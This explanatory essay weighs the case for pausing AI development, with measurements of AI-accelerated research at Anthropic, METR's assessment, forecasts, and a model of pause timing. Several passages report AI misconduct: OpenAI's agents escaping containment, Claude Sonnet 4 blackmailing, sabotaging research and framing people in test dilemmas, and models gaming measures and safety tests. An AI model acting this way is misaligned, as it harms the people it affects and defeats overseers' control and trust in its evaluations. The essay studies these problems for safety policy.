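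Rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 25%. Amodei's proposal would avoid much of this by covering only companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer would still have to start paying those costs just as it became a serious competitor.

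A limit on AI development doesn't necessarily protect the leading company, though. If the government stops companies from training models above a certain level until safety improves, the leader has to wait at that level while the others catch up. They may all be better protected from new rivals than before, but the leader loses its advantage over the rest.

Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power can also be a reason to slow down. If the first company to build AI that does its own research gains a growing advantage, a race could leave that company far ahead. A slower pace might keep several companies close together. Zuckerberg could answer that the government would then have too much power, which is a serious problem for Amodei's plan. An official who can block a dangerous model might also block one for political reasons, which is why Amodei wants a defined process for such decisions.

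Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a superintelligent assistant. That would balance power among people only if the assistants did what their owners wanted, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this. If the assistants did obey, people who wanted to build weapons would have very capable help.

Using an AI is also different from controlling it. In August, Meta said it was releasing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would soon do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. People who run those models on their own computers don't need Meta's permission, but anyone whose agent runs on Meta's servers still depends on the company. The technology newsletter Platformer accused Zuckerberg of hypocrisy, pointing to Meta's lobbying against state AI laws and to the dozens of non-disclosure agreements related to its $50 billion data centre in Louisiana.

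Nadella's answer to the problem seems better than Zuckerberg's. If the risk is that a few companies will control a slowdown, governments can give smaller developers, researchers and other countries a say in it. That would make agreement slower and harder, but no one would have to give up on coordination.

### A pause that doesn't end

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in 2023 that people who ask for a temporary pause could get a permanent one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits with no fixed end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. He was much less sure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

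Some past moratoriums were temporary, while others led to lasting restrictions. In 1974, scientists paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, but they soon resumed it. The United States also lifted its 2014 moratorium on research that could make viruses more dangerous. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning most kinds of test, and many countries have kept their bans on human cloning. Germany's first nuclear moratorium after Fukushima was supposed to last three months, but the country went on to phase out nuclear power. A government can also stop a technology without banning it. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but regulators have added so many requirements that the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

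Barnett expected an AI pause to last because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. If people fear that a model may hide its intentions, they won't be reassured when it passes a test. Ending the pause would also become more frightening over time, because the jump in capabilities that might follow would keep growing and governments could foresee it.

Enforcing the pause would get harder too. Barnett supposed that an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, so hardware would return to its old price in seven to ten years. If better training methods also halved the computing power needed every nine months, as researchers once estimated for image recognition, the cost of training a given model would return to its old level in about two years. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting decades would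 probably need a worldwide police state to detect small projects and stop researchers from sharing ideas.

Critics replied that people would give up the pause before they accepted such a state. That makes tyranny less likely, but it also means that a very long pause might fail. Advocates of a 30-year pause, unlike advocates of a two-year one, have to explain how it would survive as training gets cheaper.

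The precedents are also less worrying for AI than they look. Germany's moratorium helped a phase-out that others had long prepared. Few companies stood to profit from human cloning, whereas businesses had strong reasons to want recombinant DNA research to continue, and it did. AI companies and their investors have far more at stake than either group had, and they would start pressing governments to end a pause as soon as it began.

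Lawmakers could reduce the danger by giving a pause an end date and requiring a new vote to extend it. This would not satisfy the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Barnett's argument applies much better to that proposal, since scientists might never agree. But a pause with a fixed end date could end while the systems were still dangerous.

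Barnett's view also depended on how likely he thought a catastrophe was. He accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting one were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. Supporters of a pause can now point to what OpenAI's agents did. This doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming, but the lack of such evidence was part of Barnett's objection.

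His alternatives go further than Huang would. He was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems, both of which would need new laws.

### Whether AI needs special treatment

Zuckerberg says that people have feared being left behind by every great technology, and that each time more people ended up healthier, freer and better off. Some opponents of a pause go much further and compare AI to the spread of farming, which destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures through war, slavery and displacement. It was the end of the world for the people in those cultures, but humanity continued. These opponents think the world might likewise continue after humans if AI systems replaced them, because the lives of those systems could matter too.

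A person can believe that AI systems may one day matter morally and still oppose letting them replace humans. Farming benefited later generations, but not the hunter-gatherers whom farmers killed. People deciding about AI today are in the hunter-gatherers' position, except that they have some warning and could refuse. Most people alive would not agree to let AI replace them, however interesting its future might be.

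The record of past technologies is also less reassuring than it seems. People can look back only on technologies that humanity survived, so they would see a long record of survival even if a new technology could kill everyone. AI also differs from electricity because it can try to escape containment, as OpenAI's agents did successfully.

If AI is like earlier technologies, Huang's case against new laws is harder to make. Governments require companies to test new drugs before selling them, and they certify new aircraft before they carry passengers. Many of these rules were introduced after people died.

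## How close the threshold is, and whether anyone would recognise it

A late pause works only if someone notices AI approaching the threshold while there is still time to stop. To spot this, researchers track which tasks models can complete, what share of AI research AI does, and how fast new models improve. All three changed quickly in 2026, but forecasters still put the threshold anywhere from a few months to several years away.

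### What Anthropic reported in June

Favaro and Clark combined public test results with data from inside Anthropic. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. The length of these tasks had been doubling every seven months, then began doubling about every four. METR, which runs this test, reported only that the newer Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because measuring beyond that would have required new tasks.

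Models have also come close to the maximum score on other tests. On one that requires a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results, the success rate rose from about 20% to nearly 100% in fifteen months. According to a thread that the LessWrong user wunan shared in November 2025, models were close to the maximum score on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. The company therefore had little evidence to rule out a sudden acceleration.

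Anthropic's internal data come from real work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, up from less than 10% before February 2025, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news article (roughly, "AI giant about to go public urges you to pause AI research"). In one safety project, Claude agents proposed and tested their own ideas and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. That project had a clear score, which makes a task easier for AI. In records of research work, Claude's judgement about what to do next was better than the human's 64% of the time. That result is more relevant to research taste, which Favaro and Clark thought Claude still lacked, though choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

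Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. AI progress might level off because more chips and data can't supply a top researcher's judgement. Gains might keep compounding while people still chose the goals. Or AI might build its own successors, with only computing power limiting the pace. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the verifiable pause they called for was meant for AI that improved itself faster than society could manage the risks.

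### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September, Anthropic published a more direct estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the estimate, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks in each category and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model then rated each category from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it reached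 level 5.

Claude therefore graded its own share of the work, and an outsider can't easily check the grades. The sample also came from written records, so it probably undercounts unrecorded thinking and conversation. If so, the true share is lower than 26%. These errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, because both would have affected the earlier figure too.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts the chart but not the conclusions some people draw from it. He argues that AI can do every task someone can specify while people still do the essential, hard-to-describe work in between. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code. By his account, they ship moderately faster and still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear.

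### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the models themselves are improving, which neither the amount of code nor the share of tasks shows. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

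METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

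Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. As late as August, the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in its independent tests.

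METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

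Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions affected its findings, and it said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has a fairly good description of how the scores rose, but has to trust METR's judgement about why.

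### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes half of someone's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast.

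METR's Thomas Kwa thinks we can still learn a good deal from the eightfold rise in code. Suppose every line needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, and this took half the day. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that each line needs less of the other work than before, or that the extra lines are worth less. Assuming the code is as good as before, Kwa (2026) found that researchers were more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reply to his post was that a company might test many more ideas and find good ones about as often as before.

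Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. She notes that models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If each accounts for half of progress and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

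Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model the two matter equally, and tripling the output without more computing power takes nine times the work. With half of progress coming from better methods, this gives

speed of overall progress = ½ + ½ × √(increase in researchers' work).

| Researchers get this much more done | Better methods arrive | Overall progress |
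|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 100 times | 10 times as fast | 5.5 times as fast |

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests AI may now be multiplying researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

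That agreement offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) itself said in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. In another survey that month, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. By the formula, gains of 1.4 to 2 times would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 20%.

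Experiments would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, some developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without it. One said working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### Forecasts after November

METR's estimate moved many forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecasts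 of 2030 to 2032 for automated AI research from Cotra, Redwood Research and METR all predate METR's estimate.

The group used several methods, and these are some of their results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
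| extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic's staff and models produced about themselves, so an error in those sources would move most of the dates together. The group's model also failed to predict the acceleration, and its makers haven't settled on an explanation. That is a reason to rely less on the precise dates, though the model's error was to underestimate progress.

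Other forecasters had already given short timelines. In May, Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). After the assessment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

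These people are not all predicting the same event. Cotra says in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. AI could make some progress without people well before that, just as a tractor might plough a field without a driver but do it badly.

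### Work that is hard to check

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and, mostly, clear answers. In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If research depends on open-ended judgement, how fast people work could still limit its pace, even if AI does most of the tasks.

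Narayanan notes that even before AI, individual scientists were becoming more productive while science as a whole was, by most measures, slowing down. He suspects AI could make the slowdown worse, because researchers who use the same few models will tend to have similar ideas. Nobody would notice at once, since people can see that they are getting more done but can judge real progress only in hindsight.

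In August, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found good evidence that AI was taking over more of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or what dangers would follow (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026). Full automation might only keep the present trend going if computing power runs short or new ideas become harder to find. METR's assessment has since supplied some of the missing evidence on speed, but only for one company.

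*AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) presents a model that shows how much this disagreement matters. In it, progress takes three steps. Researchers and AI run small experiments, try the best result at full scale, and find out whether the higher score makes the AI system more useful in practice. AI can learn to predict what will work at full scale fairly easily, because running the experiment shows whether the prediction was right. Learning which gains are real is much harder, because a system can exploit flaws in a measure to score well and real-world tests take time.

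Bodkin measures research taste in standard deviations above the average researcher. In his main scenario, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI by three standard deviations at predicting what will scale, but by only half a standard deviation at judging what is really valuable. Top-expert-dominating AI then arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027.

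In the main scenario, one kind of judgement improves six times more slowly, but this delays the result by only 20 months because gains elsewhere keep speeding up the research. The rate of half a standard deviation is an assumption, and a lower rate would delay the result further. In the model, computing power also grows by about 180% a year whatever happens, but a slowdown or a shortage of chips could prevent that growth.

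Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, thinks the doubters mistake AI's weaker performance on hard-to-check tasks for slow improvement. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), he estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but he argues that most tasks can be checked eventually and that AI carries over some of what it learns from easier ones. He also thinks AI could speed up progress on these tasks by finding better learning algorithms, since that search is probably easy to check.

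### The triggers developers have written down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from computing power or other inputs.

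Anthropic came close to this threshold within weeks. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

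METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

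A measurement with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the rule applies only when the best estimate reaches 2, a company that would rather not trigger it could easily choose a method that gives 1.9. A rule that applied as soon as a doubling was plausible would have taken effect by August, according to Anthropic's own private assessment. It would also cause more false alarms, so it should require fairly little of the company at that point.

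OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. One way to reach its most serious level for self-improvement was for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI called this a lagging indicator. The other way, meant as an earlier sign, was an AI research scientist better than any human.

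The Institute for Progress would tie thresholds to particular research activities likely to cause severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would move staff and computing power from that activity to safety research or to serving customers. The institute expects that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today, so its thresholds would not satisfy someone who wants a pause.

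Narayanan prefers to watch for a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors and people no longer have enough chances to oversee the process. He thinks regulators could deal with this more easily than with limits on computing power or definitions of superintelligence. A regulator might well find it easier to see whether people still approve each stage than to measure whether progress has doubled. But the people a company keeps in the process could approve everything without understanding it.

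### Before the danger or after it

Any trigger based on the speed of progress fires late, because someone first has to collect enough results to see the change. If Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by 15 July, sixteen weeks passed before METR published its assessment. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made about seven months' worth of progress in that time. A delay of the same length therefore allows more progress as the acceleration grows.

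Even so, this trigger seems to have come before the danger, since METR judged the July models unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The time left afterwards is much less certain. Top-expert-dominating AI arrives about seven months after METR's publication in Bodkin's fast scenario and about 27 months after it in his slow one. If countries need a year to agree on a pause, they could wait for this trigger in the slow scenario but would have had to start before it in the fast one.

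Waiting for a closed loop would leave even less time. Lifland and colleagues want a pause before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, because they think companies are not on track to align one, and a misaligned researcher would shape its successors. Narayanan does not expect any one laboratory milestone to change everything at once (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). If he is right, people will have more time to react after they see the loop begin to close.

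The speed of progress is also a poor guide to where the danger lies, which was Häggström's point about driving in fog. A model could become dangerous at hacking or biology while overall progress stayed on its old trend. When agents broke out of OpenAI, no one had shown that the company had doubled its pace. A trigger based on acceleration therefore needs separate tests for particular dangerous abilities, and those tests have to stay hard enough that models can't easily pass them.

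Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. Much of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models. Anthropic allowed more scrutiny than it had to, but METR's embedded staff needed its permission to publish what they found most convincing. The company could also remove from METR's report the data that best explained the acceleration. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

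## When a month of delay buys the most safety

People who want an early pause and people who want a late one are often weighing the same trade-off. Safety research done now can protect every later AI model, but research done later may achieve more. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both effects and works out which starting date reduces the danger most.

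The model begins when AI automates software engineering (the Automated Coder) and ends when AI beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, the period between them lasts 18 months. The company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Because AI speeds up its own development, capability rises slowly for a year and covers the upper half of its range in the last three months.

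### Two dangers and one protection

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is

1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month, for example, adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

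Part of the hazard comes from running the current model. This part builds up with every month of use, and faster for a stronger model. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. A pause suspends this second part, but the company still faces the danger of the model it already runs. A company that slowed down and learned nothing would therefore make a catastrophe more likely, because it would make the same advances and spend longer at each level.

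Delay helps when researchers use the time to learn. Gan treats what they learn as a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to the stock halves the danger of the current model and of every later one. With the usual 5% of computing power, the stock grows by 0.0861 a month, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

The 8.3% is not a measurement but rests on the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety assessments could cut the risk from 75% to about 40% while the leading country stayed ahead of its rival. Gan models this as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stops growing, and solves for the rate of learning that would bring the risk down to 40%.

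### What one month is worth

Suppose the company stops for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done, a month late. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. The new knowledge removes a fraction m of the hazard ahead, which saves m × A. The extra month with the current model costs w. The value of the month is therefore

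v = mA − w.

At the start of the path,

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

A 12-month pause is worth less than twelve times this, because each month removes 8.3% of a hazard that earlier months have already reduced. It counts as

(1 − e^(−12 × 0.0861)) ÷ 0.0861 ≈ 7.48 effective months.

Multiplying 7.48 by 0.117 gives a reduction of 0.875 in the cumulative hazard, from 1.386 to 0.511, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the rate of learning to produce that 40%, so the calculation checks the arithmetic but isn't evidence that a real pause would reduce the risk as much.

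The formula is more informative about later starting dates. The figures below follow from it and the paper's other equations. The last column shows how productive a pause would have to be to break even, as a share of the assumed 8.3% a month, if the full-speed risk stayed at 75%.

| Pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Monthly hazard of standing still | Value of a month | Productivity needed to break even |
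|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the Automated Coder | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 2% |
| month 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 4% |
| month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 17% |
| month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 57% |
| month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 321% |

The value of a month of delay hardly changes for the first half year, then falls sharply and turns negative at month 15.9. About two-thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead at that point, but pausing has become more than 30 times as dangerous as it was at the start. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

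In this model, a company loses nothing by stopping at month 6 instead of month 12, but if it stops at month 17 instead of month 15, pausing is worse than not pausing at all. That is a strong reason for a company unsure of its position on the path to err on the early side, as Häggström's driver in the fog should.

Doubts about how productive safety research will be also favour an early start. At the beginning of the path, a pause lowers the risk even if research is only a fiftieth as productive as assumed, but by month 15 research must be more than half as productive as assumed for a pause to help. Even at the start, the reduction can be very small. If research removed only 10% of the hazard a year, the higher of the rates Bostrom assumed before AGI, a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to about 72%.

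### When waiting wins

The analysis so far assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every point on the path and that its results last. Gan relaxes both assumptions. In some cases, safety research becomes three times as productive between the first milestone and the last, because researchers get stronger models to work with. In others, half of the knowledge gained at the start has lost its value by the end, because methods that worked on early models no longer work on later ones.

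The next table compares 12-month pauses in which the company moves its computing power from capabilities to safety. After the pause, it follows its original path a year late. The risk at full speed is 75% in every case.

| Productivity at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
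|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | all | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times | all | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| the same | half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times | half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Research becomes more productive as capability rises, but this alone does not justify waiting, because capability rises slowly at first. Losing half of the early knowledge moves the best start for a pause by two months and lowers the risk by 0.03 points. The best start moves much later, to month 9.2, only when both effects apply. A pause then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

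Even month 9.2 is early for people who want to wait. By the paper's equations, AI is then less than a fifth of the way from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and safety research is only about 22% more productive than at the start. Bostrom would pause after AGI exists, when he expects a sudden burst of progress on safety. In Gan's model, safety research productivity triples much more gradually, over the whole path, so Gan has not shown that Bostrom's timing is wrong if the burst comes.

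A company has to choose without knowing which case it is in. If it starts at once when waiting would have been better, it loses about 3 points of safety. If it waits until month 9.2 but research turns out to be equally productive throughout, with lasting results, then under the same equations risk falls by about 51 points instead of 60, a loss of about 9. If these were the only two possibilities, waiting would make sense only for a company about three-quarters sure that research would become more productive and that early results would fade.

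A slower path makes waiting look better. When Gan stretches the 18 months to 36, losing half of the early knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3, though the gain is still only about one point. If productivity also triples, the best start is month 26.1 and the gain is about 6 points. The AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, so 36 is a slow case, but a deliberate slowdown could produce it.

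### What the company does while it waits

The date of a pause matters less than how the company uses the time. In the main scenario, a well-timed year-long pause lowers the risk by about 55 points if the company gives the freed computing power to safety research, and by about 12 if it gives all of it to customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research without delaying capability research lowers the risk by 29 points. A rule that stopped training but let the company sell the spare capacity would lose most of the pause's safety benefit.

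One worry in the debate that Alexander summarised in 2023 was that companies would make one large jump after a pause. Gan finds that in the model such a jump can reduce risk, even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the early AI model is fairly safe to keep running. When work resumes, the company has four times the computing power, so it moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and avoids about 0.201 of hazard, for a net fall in risk of 4.7 points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

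This result depends on a step to a stronger model being equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about a jump in capability think a faster step is more dangerous. If they are right, catching up quickly after a delay could cancel the safety gained or make the delay harmful overall.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government might promise its citizens that the danger will never exceed some monthly level and, to keep a rival from overtaking, that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Gan asks whether it could keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The limit in the scenario is 0.0492 a month for all leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the last model would pose about 57 times that much danger, even if nobody were trying to go further.

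Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it under the limit. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, for a total of 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the 12-month limit on delay.

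One policy is for the company to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow its original path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At 69%, the remaining risk is 8%. However, customers get no service until month 30, which few companies could survive.

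Stronger evidence that safety research works would greatly reduce what customers lose under the promise. A government sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could ask for 7.5 months of it at the start, followed by a path on which customers get 39% of the computing power. This would also leave a risk of 8%. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of the value from the first two years.

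A limit on danger can also rule out the best date for a pause. Suppose productivity triples, half of the early knowledge fades, and the government sets a looser limit of 0.15 a month. The company can then keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if the pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Knowledge from an earlier pause is too weak and fades too much to protect the last models, and the company will already have broken the limit before a later pause begins. At the stricter limit of 0.0492, no starting date works for a pause of this kind.

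### What the model assumes

Five of the main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks, the number of leading companies, and the year a rival would need to catch up. Gan calls the resulting numbers an illustration of what those judgements imply. Other people put the risk far lower. In surveys of AI researchers, for example, the median estimates are 5% to 10%. A lower risk wouldn't change the best date, because it shrinks the danger ahead and the danger of standing still in the same proportion, but it would make the pause less beneficial. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the pause that cuts a 75% risk to 40% would cut it to about 4%.

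"Starting at once" also means something different here than it does for Dickens or Krueger. Month zero is when the Automated Coder arrives, and many people would already call a pause at that point late. The model does not compare it with a pause several years earlier, when AI systems were weaker and safety researchers had less to study. It supports stopping near the beginning of AI's takeover of AI research instead of near the end. People who want to stop this year would need another argument, such as Dickens's point that stopping will get harder.

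In the model, the rival only sets a deadline. It doesn't speed up when it sees the leader stop, and it can't agree to stop too. The company in the model also obeys every rule. The danger ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives, on the theory that such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. If the danger continued, a late pause would look better, because whatever researchers learned at the end would protect everyone afterwards.

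### Whether early safety work carries over

In the model, early research is valuable because it protects later systems. The clearest recent evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The team traced this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, which worked well enough while people mostly used the models to chat but failed when the models began to act as agents with tools.

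This is the kind of loss Gan means by early knowledge fading. A method that protected one generation and its uses protected the next less well, even though nobody had made a mistake in the original work.

The repair carried over much better when the model learned reasons as well as behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%. The team then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These worked as well as the best of the similar examples with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

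A good score on the test could be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A company that judged its progress by the test score would have overestimated how much its research had improved safety.

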